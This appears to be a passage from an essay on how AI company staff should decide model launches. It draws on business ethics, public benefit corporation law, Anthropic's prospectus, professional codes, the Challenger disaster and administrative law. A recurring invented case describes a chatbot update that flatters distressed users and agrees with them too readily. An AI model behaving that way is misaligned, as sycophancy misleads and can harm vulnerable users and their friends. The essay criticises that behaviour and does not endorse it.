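The philosopher Joseph Heath accepts that companies may seek profit, but limits how they may do so. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society tolerates profit-seeking because competition can make it benefit the public, by pushing companies to produce what people want at the lowest cost. Economic theory supports this only when prices reflect all the costs of a product, buyers know what they are getting, and no seller is powerful enough to dictate the price. When these conditions fail, a company can profit without creating anything of value, for example by dumping waste on its neighbours.

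The law forbids many such practices, but legislators can't anticipate them all, and some rules would cost too much to enforce. Heath concludes that companies have a moral duty not to exploit the market failures that the law misses, whether by pushing costs onto third parties or by taking advantage of customers' ignorance. This is known as the market failures approach. It doesn't require staff to promote whatever they think is good for society, so Heath keeps much of Friedman's suspicion of unelected people who try to do so.

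On Heath's reasoning, the company in the example should count the whole $5 million and delay. The victims of a cyberattack never agreed to bear the cost of the launch, and the company profits only because it doesn't have to pay them. Customers' ignorance matters too, because if users can't tell honest praise from flattery, their preference for the flattering model is weak evidence that it is better.

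But nobody enforces this duty, and a rival may ignore it. Much then depends on whether the rival would step in, as in Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. If more than 60% of the expected harm moves to the rival, the delay prevents less than $2 million of it and costs more than it saves, even when all the harm is counted. More broadly, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one condition for an efficient market already fails, satisfying the others may not bring the market any closer to efficiency.

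Heath's version also gives some discretion back to staff, who have to decide whether users understand a product well enough and which of its effects count as costs to third parties. These questions are narrower than what would be best for humanity, and evidence can help answer them, but the owners may still disagree with the staff's judgements.

### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Friedman accepted that owners could set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their owners have chosen a purpose between a hospital's and an ordinary company's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, lists three things the company must balance: the financial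 interests of its shareholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Delaware's public benefit corporation statute requires the board to balance these interests but doesn't rank them. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. Owning the company's shares isn't by itself a conflict of interest for this purpose. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the statute doesn't require it to publish the report or have it independently audited.

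Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily own. Users and victims can't sue to enforce the duty because, under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. They can still bring ordinary claims, such as product liability. OpenAI's commitments to two state attorneys general add public oversight that the statute does not provide.

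Public benefit corporations differ most in law from ordinary companies when someone offers to buy them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 merely because they distrusted him with a public forum. A public benefit corporation could have considered that concern. The legal difference is smaller for launch decisions. Courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide latitude over business decisions they make carefully and in good faith, so those companies can also delay a product for safety reasons.

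### What Anthropic told its investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic promised to pursue its mission but repeatedly warned that it might fail. It told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its "Company Purpose", and that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also gave a warning that bears directly on deployment, that new models could develop so quickly that it lacks the time to evaluate and safeguard them. These warnings show that investors knew about the risks, but not how likely Anthropic thinks they are, because companies commonly include long lists of risks, partly to protect themselves if disappointed investors sue.

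Those investors will have little control. A single special share, which carries no right to profits, gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent, and Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control that committee. Gadinis pointed out that the trust can't make everyday decisions for management and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

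This arrangement protects management from investors who want faster launches, but ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders if the founders want to launch too early. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

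Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. He added that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

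The promise goes further than Anthropic's release policy, which requires a delay in only two situations. It is also hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which thezvi takes to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research. He thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also has large bills, including computing contracts that the Los Angeles Times puts at roughly $500 billion, many of which it can't cancel.

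Staff who accept Friedman's argument may object that a manager who delays a launch for safety is spending shareholders' money against their wishes. The prospectus weakens that objection, because people who bought the shares knew the company might put safety ahead of profit. A manager who launches can also cite it, because it lists shareholders' financial interests among the three things the board must balance.

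### What the view advises about the chatbot update

In the invented case, an update raised user ratings by 4%, but testers worry that it agrees too readily with distressed users. On Friedman's view, the testers should report the problem fully and leave the decision to the executive. She should then weigh the cost of losing a week to the rival against the likely cost to the company of lawsuits, bad publicity and a forced withdrawal. The higher ratings may be worth more than they appear, since a consumer product can help a developer win business customers. Anthropic, for example, describes individual users in its prospectus as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they go on to recommend Claude at work.

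Lawsuits are unlikely and the company can restore the old version quickly, so she would probably launch and watch for complaints. Her one reason to hesitate is that Friedman thought companies should compete without deception, and the company would be selling the chatbot as helpful while suspecting that it tells vulnerable people what they want to hear.

Heath's version gives that worry much more weight. Distressed users can't easily recognise the fault, and the friends they turn against never chose to use the product. The company should not profit from either fact, so the executive should delay the general release until the testers have measured the problem. Meanwhile, she could offer the update to volunteers and tell them plainly what the testers found. The volunteers would then know about the fault, and their use would provide some of the missing evidence, but their friends would still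 be unprotected. If the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors could lawfully support her whether she waits or launches.

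## The view that AI staff have professional duties to the public

Heath's duty not to exploit market failures applies to anyone who runs a business. Doctors, lawyers and engineers also have professional responsibilities, which come with their occupation and can limit what an employer may ask of them. A hospital can't order a surgeon to operate on a patient who has refused, even if the operation would be profitable. On the professional view, AI staff have similar duties to the public, so an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe should refuse to approve it even if the owners want to launch.

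### What makes an occupation a profession

The philosopher Michael Davis defines a profession as a group of people in one occupation who organise voluntarily to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal, and who hold themselves to more than the law, the market and ordinary morality require. Doctors, for example, serve health. On this definition, an occupation doesn't become a profession through high pay, long training or a licence.

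In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), Davis argues that a code of ethics is an agreement among people who might otherwise undercut one another. If an engineer refuses to approve a weak part and her employer can easily find a colleague who will sign, she may lose her job and protect nobody. If most engineers follow the same code, the colleague will refuse too, and the employer has little to gain by pressing either of them. Anthropic describes the same problem among companies when it argues against pausing alone. A code of the kind Davis describes gives an engineer very little protection if few others follow it.

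### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, adopted its current code in 2018. Under the code, members must make the public good their central concern and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it often as its use changes, or not deploy it. Members must report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. But misguided reports can also do harm, according to the code.

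The US National Society of Professional Engineers has firmer rules on refusal. Its members must put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. They may not sign plans that fall short of engineering standards, and if an employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. A 1999 code for software engineers, written by the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, comes closest to covering a launch decision. It allows engineers to approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe, has passed appropriate tests and does not diminish quality of life, and it allows them to serve their employer only as far as the public interest permits.

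These codes bind only people who accept them, and the ACM's main penalty is expulsion. Reading a code may also have little effect on people's decisions. Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas, and found that those told to consider the ACM code answered no differently from those who were not. But the experiment tested only the text of the code, and Davis's argument depends on colleagues who will back a refusal.

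### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast for the night was well below freezing, and they feared that the rubber rings in each booster's joints would seal too slowly in the cold and let hot gas escape. Gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

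NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold was not obvious. In a private discussion among Thiokol's staff, the senior executive Jerald Mason told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four managers recommended the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

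Davis explains why Mason's request was mistaken. A manager may weigh a risk against an important customer's wishes, but Lund's post called for an engineer, and others relied on him to put safety first. The request also shifted the burden of proof. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove it was safe. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position before the GPT-4o update, with only an impression as evidence.

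The sociologist Diane Vaughan was less flattering to the engineers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers and engineers had approved flight after flight despite damage to the seals, until they regarded the damage as normal. She argued that the managers broke no rules that night and that the engineers' case was weak by the standards both groups used. If she is right, protecting engineers who object is not enough, because a whole profession can get used to a fault.

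### The excuses that AI staff give

Challenger's engineers knew which part worried them and who made it, but a chatbot's behaviour comes from many people's work, which makes blame easier to avoid. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* explains that when people make a decision together, it becomes hard to say who is responsible, and each of them may take the ethics of their own part less seriously.

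Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) argue in *Excuses, excuses* that the problem of many hands does not free AI engineers from moral responsibility. They draw partly on Arthur Applbaum's work on whether professional roles can justify conduct that would otherwise be wrong. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) summarises their replies to four common excuses.

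Some engineers say they are responsible only for a system's intended use. Others reply that anyone who can foresee a misuse must at least design against it. This reply is convincing for a model that can write attack software, because its makers test for that ability and so clearly foresee the danger.

Others say they can't predict what people will do with a model. Griffin, Green and Welie respond that the people who select and refine the data are in the best position to anticipate misuse. That seems too strong for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, since even the company's own testers can miss a fault. But ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who chose not to look. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, on whom the paper also draws, described a railway official who learned to take no interest in what his trains carried and later scheduled trains to extermination camps.

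Engineers may say they were compelled because management gave the order. They still choose many of a model's settings and performance thresholds, so they cannot claim to have had no choice at all, but this freedom does not let them stop a launch. An engineer who used what freedom she had and objected to the decisions she could not change deserves less blame than the executive who overruled her.

Finally, some engineers regard harms such as bias or job losses as an inevitable part of progress. Griffin, Green and Welie answer that people who expect a harm have all the more reason to reduce it. Engineers may be able to limit a harm even if they can't prevent it entirely.

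The paper puts only part of the blame on individuals. MacIntyre thought that moral agents must see themselves as more than their roles, and must have colleagues who will question their choices and a workplace that lets them act. Drawing on 12 earlier studies, the paper concludes that many AI engineers meet the first condition but lack such colleagues. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Tricia Griffin would leave legal responsibility with companies or chief executives but make engineers accountable, meaning that they should have to explain the choices they made.

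### Forty people who build health-care models

Earlier evidence shows how people pass responsibility on. Between July 2019 and July 2020, Nichol, Halley and colleagues interviewed 40 people in the United States who worked on predictive models for health care, including 16 senior managers (*Not in my AI*, 2022). The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation but not directly about responsibility, so participants raised that subject themselves.

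Nichol and colleagues found eight ways in which participants distanced themselves from harm. In four, participants played down the risk by saying that health care was no different from other fields, that current practice was worse, that the benefits justified the risks, or that the danger lay in other kinds of AI. In the other four, they shifted responsibility to the clinician who makes the final decision, users who misuse the product, people with other expertise, or regulators. One participant compared a model to a cartoon dog that points at a patient and leaves the clinician to take a look.

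Some of these statements may be true. Current practice could well be worse than a model, and a doctor who can overrule a prediction shares responsibility for the result. But these statements become excuses when nobody checks whether the doctor has the time or knowledge to disagree.

A largely separate group accepted responsibility. One member explained that an insurance model can make different kinds of mistake, and that the managers who use it rarely understand the setting that controls the balance between them. This participant would rather pay claims than deny them, and would adjust the model accordingly, a clear use of discretion that the insurer might not have agreed with. The groups overlapped somewhat, since one participant wanted the product to benefit patients but was also content to rely on federal law to prevent a harm that colleagues had raised.

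Few of those who recognised a moral problem described doing anything about it. Nichol and colleagues suggest that the others may have lacked the knowledge or power to act. The sample was small, and the interviews can't show how common each attitude is, or how staff at today's large AI companies think.

### Sharma's proposal for a licensed profession

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes giving engineers that power by law. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence, which would require standard training and a competence test. Engineers would work with experts to write technical and ethical standards for particular fields, and would police their own profession. An engineer who fell below a minimum standard could lose the right to work and face a malpractice claim.

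Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. One review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use. Yet hospitals were already using some tools, and engineers had built, tested and deployed certain systems within four weeks. Under her scheme, basic errors in such a product would be malpractice, so its engineers would have a personal reason to refuse such a short schedule.

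The standard would be customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession ordinarily do. In most negligence cases, American courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable conduct but can still find the whole industry careless. In medicine, they have traditionally let professional custom set the standard, so a doctor who follows accepted practice has a strong defence even if the patient dies. Sharma wants AI engineers to have the same protection. It would also help them resist an employer, because an engineer told to skip a test could reply that she would lose her defence and perhaps her licence.

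### Duties to the people who use a chatbot

Under Sharma's view, engineers would owe duties to the public at large. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts instead from a company's relationship with each user. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, controls another person's important interests and must use that control for the person's benefit. Lange argues that a company becomes a fiduciary when it designs an assistant to appear to act for its users and invites them to rely on it over time. This would usually apply to a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details. The duties fall on whoever controls the relevant feature, normally the company, and staff would carry them out.

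There are four duties. Loyalty forbids the company from putting its own interests above the user's, and a conflict of interest can breach this duty even if nobody is harmed. Care requires competent judgement, including trying to detect harms that users can't see for themselves. Candour requires the company to disclose important facts and changes. Good faith limits the reasons for which the company may change a product that people have come to rely on.

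Lange's treatment of user ratings is useful for launch decisions. Ratings are an imperfect sign of whether a product helps people, so relying on them too much is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that ratings mislead but doesn't correct the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied directly to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. The company must then remove the conflict or keep it from influencing decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the model's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. That could rule out much current practice, since Lange thinks engagement is hard to separate from the goals of training.

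The hardest problem is deciding what to do when users and the public want different things. Under Lange's definition, loyalty forbids a company to put third parties' interests above those of its users. Taken alone, this duty would favour helping a man find a former partner's new address. But Lange also holds that good faith lets a company change its product to prevent abuse or protect third parties, provided safety is its real reason.

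Older professions have long faced such conflicts. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court ruled that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim, despite the duty of confidentiality. The engineering codes go further and put the public first. Staff could combine the two approaches by serving users loyally within limits that protect everyone else. This works for serious threats to identifiable people but helps less with a chatbot that writes one-sided complaint letters, which may serve each user well while burdening the people who have to answer them.

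Users' interests can also conflict with each other. A default that challenges people more often might help those who are distressed and irritate those who only want a letter edited. Lange leaves such conflicts for later work. Trust law requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially, but the trustee must still decide what fair treatment would be.

### Saunders's principles

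William Saunders, who worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years, wrote eight principles for staff whose decisions could cause a disaster, published in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He developed them by imagining himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project. He distrusts the rule of choosing whatever seems likely to have the best consequences, because people under pressure misjudge consequences. He intends the principles to limit the damage if they do.

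Two of them apply directly to launches. Decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least include people with no conflict of interest. They should also not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders thinks a benefit 1.1 times the expected harm is not enough, but ten times might be. For the earlier example of a launch with $5 million in expected harm, he might want benefits of about $50 million. He also ranks evidence of safety. The strongest is mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, and the weakest is "vibes", the feeling of people who have used a system briefly and noticed nothing wrong.

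Four more principles concern races with rivals. Staff should know when they would stop racing, check how close the rival is, compare the danger of losing with the danger of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The last two principles are that staff should deny power to unaccountable people and notice when they themselves can no longer uphold their principles. In that case, the safest default is usually to leave.

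Saunders also gives an example of staff changing a rule. He recalls that an early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not address whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the highest level of risk. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. He remained uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers, and later resigned. He says that many, perhaps all, of those who spoke up have since left. Leaving, as Saunders advises, may protect a person's integrity, but by Davis's reasoning it protects the public only if the replacement has the same principles.

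### Whether AI work can be a profession

Nobody needs a licence to train or release a model, so an engineer who refuses on principle is easy to replace. An American licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. But many American engineers in industry work without a licence, and Davis would still count them as professionals because they share a code and expect one another to follow it. AI staff could also start by adopting a code and holding one another to it, though their refusals would have less effect until enough of them joined.

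The lack of agreed standards is a more serious difficulty. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should apply a professional standard of care to AI engineers while their field is young and they disagree about good practice. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) notes that failing to meet accepted standards for training and testing could justify blame, if such standards existed. A robotics engineer told Griffin that nobody asks about ethics during development, although people may complain afterwards, and that "we don't have explicit guidelines on how to do it".

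Sharma replies that professional institutions can improve an immature field. That is plausible for medical tools, where researchers already agree on many ways to measure accuracy. For a chatbot's personality, an early standard of customary care might protect bad habits. If no other company tested for sycophancy in April 2025, OpenAI could have argued that its launch followed industry custom. An American court rejected a similar defence in the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts would need to keep the power to reject this defence from AI companies, at least until the profession had standards worth following.

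An AI model has no single author comparable to the engineer who can seal a building's plans. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that many did not think it was their job to answer questions about a system's possible harms, partly because products combine modules made by many people. Product managers, lawyers and executives also shape the launch, and an engineering code may not bind them. *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, published in The New Atlantis, objects more generally to relying on programmers' good character.

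A company could meet part of this objection by naming a qualified person who must approve each launch in writing. Like an engineer who seals a building's plans, that person would not have made every choice, but would have to ask questions and could refuse to sign. The signature would not absolve the others, because several people can each be to blame for the same harm.

Professions can also serve themselves. Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing let doctors restrict entry to their occupation and raise their own incomes. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) estimated that American workers with a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. An AI guild could exclude self-taught engineers, favour large companies that can afford the training, and judge its own members leniently. Including outsiders on the disciplinary body would help. Half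 the members of the council that governs Britain's medical regulator are not doctors. Requiring a licence only for people who approve high-risk launches would also leave most AI work open to anyone.

### What the view advises about the chatbot update

The testers in the invented case should record what they saw, including the reply to the man who thinks his friends have turned against him, and state what they don't know. If the company asks them to approve the update, they should refuse, because they lack the good grounds that the software engineering code requires. They should take the matter to senior management before going to anyone outside the company, because the evidence is thin and nobody faces the kind of immediate danger that Challenger's crew did.

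The executive should make the product team show that the update is safe enough, rather than make the testers prove that it is harmful. She therefore delays the general release. The 4% rise in ratings isn't enough to decide the question, and on Lange's account, launching because of it would be disloyal if she knows that users reward flattery. Lange's duties protect the man who uses the chatbot, while the engineers' duty to the public covers his friends.

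Heath's version also favoured delay, with a trial for volunteers who know about the fault. Lange would ask for more than a warning, because people forget warnings or assume that the current conversation is an exception. A distressed volunteer may be the least able to notice when the chatbot is flattering him. Staff would have to monitor the trial for signs of harm, with the volunteers' consent, and be ready to end it.

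## The view that AI staff should judge as impartial officials do

AI work requires no licence and has few agreed standards, so it is hard for staff to rely on professional norms when they use their judgement. Public officials make similar choices under much older standards. Rules often don't settle which family should get a public flat or whether a dirty restaurant may stay open, and courts and political theorists have worked out in some detail how officials should decide such cases. On the view that AI staff should follow the same standards, they should be impartial, which means deciding each case only on considerations relevant to the decision's purpose, whoever is affected.

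### How routines become policy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with people and have a lot of discretion over how they treat them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that these employees make policy as well as carry it out.

Officials have discretion because rules can't settle every case. Legislators can't foresee everyone's circumstances, and the goals they set are often vague or conflicting, as when police must keep order and also respect people's liberty. Adding rules doesn't always reduce discretion. Lipsky pointed out that an agency can have so many rules that its staff can enforce only some of them, and the staff then choose which.

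Staff are also short of time. When a public service improves, more people ask for it, so staff rarely catch up. They cope by developing routines, such as making people wait, telling them little about what else they could claim, or referring difficult cases elsewhere. Some choose the clients most likely to succeed, which Lipsky called creaming. For example, a job counsellor whose manager counts placements can look successful by helping people who would have found work anyway.

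These routines become policy because the public experiences only what staff do. Suppose a law promises emergency grants to anyone in urgent need, but busy officials approve only people who arrive with complete paperwork. For applicants, the policy is to pay only people with complete paperwork, though no legislator voted for that.

The same thing could happen in an AI company. Suppose a developer offers a less restricted model to anyone with a "legitimate security need". It gets 600 applications a week, and its two reviewers each spend 35 hours reading them. That allows seven minutes per application, which is too little to check what a stranger does for a living. The reviewers start approving anyone with an email address from a university or a well-known company and set the rest aside. Independent researchers then wait indefinitely under a policy that the developer never adopted and may not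 know about.

These reviewers fit Lipsky's description well, but most of the staff who prepare a launch don't. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, notes that street-level bureaucrats are at the bottom of their organisations, deal directly with clients and have meaningful discretion. An employee who sets a chatbot's default behaviour affects millions of conversations without taking part in any. That employee is more like an official who designs the software that decides benefit claims. Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, describe research showing that automation has moved discretion away from street-level staff and towards "systems-level bureaucracies". Designers usually have more than seven minutes for a decision, but they never meet the person whose case is unusual.

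### Three ways to narrow a job

Zacka worked for eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. His first day fell at the start of the season for help with heating costs, and the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments. When he explained this to a man with two screaming children, the man shouted at him. Zacka sympathised and thought of setting his other tasks aside to help, but he also wanted to put the man in his place. Instead, he stared at him blankly, said he was just doing his job and moved on. That afternoon, he learned that he had some power over the outcome after all, when a case manager told him he could send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to see her.

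Each of these impulses can become what Zacka calls a reductive disposition, a settled way of seeing the job that leaves part of it out. Caregivers devote themselves to some clients at the expense of others. Enforcers concentrate on the rules and on catching people who cheat. Indifferent officials process cases without engaging with the people in them. All three may be honest, competent and dedicated, so the problem is harder to notice than corruption. Zacka thinks officials drift into these dispositions because they can't meet every demand of the job. They are supposed to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to each person's needs, and they relieve the pressure by attending to only some of these demands.

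Zacka doesn't discuss AI staff, but they could narrow their jobs in similar ways. A reviewer who has seen many frauds may treat every odd request as an attack. A designer moved by letters from grateful users may resist any change that would make a chatbot less warm. Someone with a long queue of complaints may close each one with a standard reply. The division of work may encourage this, since safety staff spend their days looking for misuse while product staff study what users like.

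In Zacka's remedy, individuals need habits that help them cope with the strain without shutting out part of the job. Groups need members with different dispositions, because an enforcer may notice what a caregiver misses. Managers have to maintain competing pressures so that, for example, a speed target doesn't crowd out fairness. But if those pressures conflict too sharply, they create what Zacka calls impossible situations, in which staff can no longer act with integrity.

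The advice about groups gives an AI company a reason to have safety, product and support staff judge a launch together. But a varied group isn't enough by itself. Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update, some testers were uneasy about it while users liked it, and the company went ahead because it gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

### Impartiality when policy is silent

Zacka holds that impartial officials treat clients according to principles that the clients could reasonably be expected to endorse. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell define impartiality more strictly in *What Is Quality of Government?* (2008). When officials implement a law or policy, they should consider only those facts about a person or case that the law or policy stipulates beforehand. This definition explains what is wrong with bribery, discrimination and favours for relatives.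 An official who gives her cousin a flat because he is her cousin relies on a fact that the housing policy doesn't mention.

The definition is hard to apply to discretion, which staff use where policy gives no answer. If two families equally meet every condition for the last flat, the definition leaves the official nothing else to consider. She could draw lots, which works well when candidates are equally suitable, and so could an AI company with 100 suitable applicants for 20 places in an early trial. But a company can't sensibly draw lots over whether to launch a chatbot that may flatter distressed users. Staff need to consider the testers' worry, and the definition, read literally, rules this out because no policy mentioned the worry beforehand.

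Staff can avoid this problem by considering the policy's purpose. Public housing exists to give people decent homes, so damp walls and a child's asthma are relevant even if the rules don't mention them, while being related to the official is not relevant. Dworkin thought that standards beyond the written rules can bind a judge too. This approach keeps the appeal of Rothstein and Teorell's definition but loses its certainty, because people can disagree about what a policy is for.

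Rothstein and Teorell's definition covers how officials apply a policy, not what the policy should contain. A company rule that gave early access to the customers who spent the most would satisfy the definition if staff applied it consistently. Officials mostly avoid this problem because, in a democracy, elected legislators are responsible for a policy's content. In an AI company, the same leadership writes the policy and oversees its application.

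### Heath on the values of civil servants

Joseph Heath, whose market failures approach limits how companies may seek profit, also writes about how civil servants should settle questions that politicians leave open. In *The Machinery of Government* (2020), he argues that legislators delegate so much that officials can't simply carry out orders. Zacka quotes him as saying that public administration has a "job to do" that doesn't depend on the wishes of the current government. According to Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Heath values a permanent civil service because it keeps services running from day to day, plans beyond the next election and corrects governments that change course too sharply.

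Heath draws the values for this job from the practice of modern liberal states. Officials should look for efficient solutions, treat citizens as equals and respect individual liberty, while staying neutral between people's competing ideas of a good life. He defends cost-benefit analysis partly because it helps officials stay neutral. An official who values a quieter street at what its residents would pay for it relies on their preferences rather than her own.

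These values would give AI staff more guidance than a general duty to benefit humanity would. Efficiency would require them to consider harm to outsiders, as in Heath's theory of business. Equality would count against a default that works well for confident writers and badly for other people. Liberty would count against refusing an adult a lawful story because a reviewer finds it distasteful. But the values can conflict. For example, liberty favours letting people choose a chatbot that agrees with them, even though a person in distress may not be able to make that choice well.

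Neutrality is also harder for AI companies than for governments. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) points out that a legislature can stay out of an area of life by passing no law about it, whereas the designers of a digital system have to make each option possible before anyone can use it. A chatbot has to respond to the man who writes that his friends have turned against him. It can agree with him, question his account or change the subject, and each response reflects a view of how to treat him. Although designers can't be neutral, Lazar thinks they should still aim for a society with room for many ways of life. Heath's values can therefore help AI staff decide what to weigh, but they will find it harder than civil servants to show that they aren't imposing their own views.

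### Duties from administrative law

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. Courts check how an official reached a decision, and don't usually substitute their own. They have developed several duties that apply to officials even when a statute leaves the outcome open.

One duty is to give reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted that automatic belts would save many lives, because people could detach them, but it hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags instead. English law has no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and courts impose one in many situations. An executive with such a duty could still launch a chatbot against her testers' advice, but she would have to explain why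 their worry didn't persuade her.

Officials should treat like cases alike. American agencies can change a policy, but they have to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy. A company that followed this rule and gave one hospital early access would have to give it to a similar hospital as well, or identify a relevant difference between them.

The rule against bias covers appearances as well as actual influence. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling in favour of a canal company because the judge, the Lord Chancellor, owned shares in the company, though nobody supposed the shares had influenced him. When a decision-maker has no direct financial stake, English courts now ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias.

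Finally, officials must keep an open mind even when they have a policy. Britain once offered grants for industrial equipment, but the ministry refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, challenged the refusal. In 1970 the House of Lords ruled for the ministry, holding that a public body may follow such a policy if it is always willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

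This last duty removes part of the difficulty with Rothstein and Teorell's definition, because staff can set a policy beforehand and still consider a relevant fact that nobody foresaw. But as Zacka points out, controls like these duties only prohibit certain actions, so an official who obeys them all still has to choose among the remaining options.

These duties also bind private companies only in special cases. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, online platforms must give users reasons when they remove posts or suspend accounts. In most other decisions, an AI company that followed the duties would do so by choice, and no court would check how well it followed them.

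### The argument for treating AI staff like officials

Since AI companies are private, a defender of the view has to explain why their staff should accept standards that courts designed for governments. Lazar's work on private power supports much of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Governing means settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community.
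2. Companies that deploy widely used AI systems govern their users by deciding what people can do with those systems.
3. Good results are not enough to justify governing power. Those who hold it must also use fair procedures and have proper authority.
4. Fair procedures are open, consistent and accountable, and they let people influence and resist decisions.
5. When a company's rules run out, its staff exercise part of this power.
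6. The standards for impartial officials are a well-tested way of using discretion fairly.
7. AI staff should therefore follow those standards when they use discretion over other people.

Lazar argues for the first four premises. In his view, training a model to refuse to give instructions for making a bomb governs the person who asks, because it takes away an option. He also objects that AI companies decide safety questions unilaterally and without openness. But he writes about companies, their leaders and system designers, and doesn't compare company staff with civil servants.

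The claim that staff share in the company's power is an inference from Lipsky, who wrote about public employees decades before OpenAI existed. It is fairly safe, since the reviewers with seven minutes per application plainly affect who gets the model. The claim that officials' standards suit AI companies is a weaker inference, because a procedure that works in a ministry may be too slow or too costly for a company. Lazar gives this second claim some support by arguing that people accept human discretion under the law because those who use it have proper authority, are trustworthy and can be held individually accountable for abuses.

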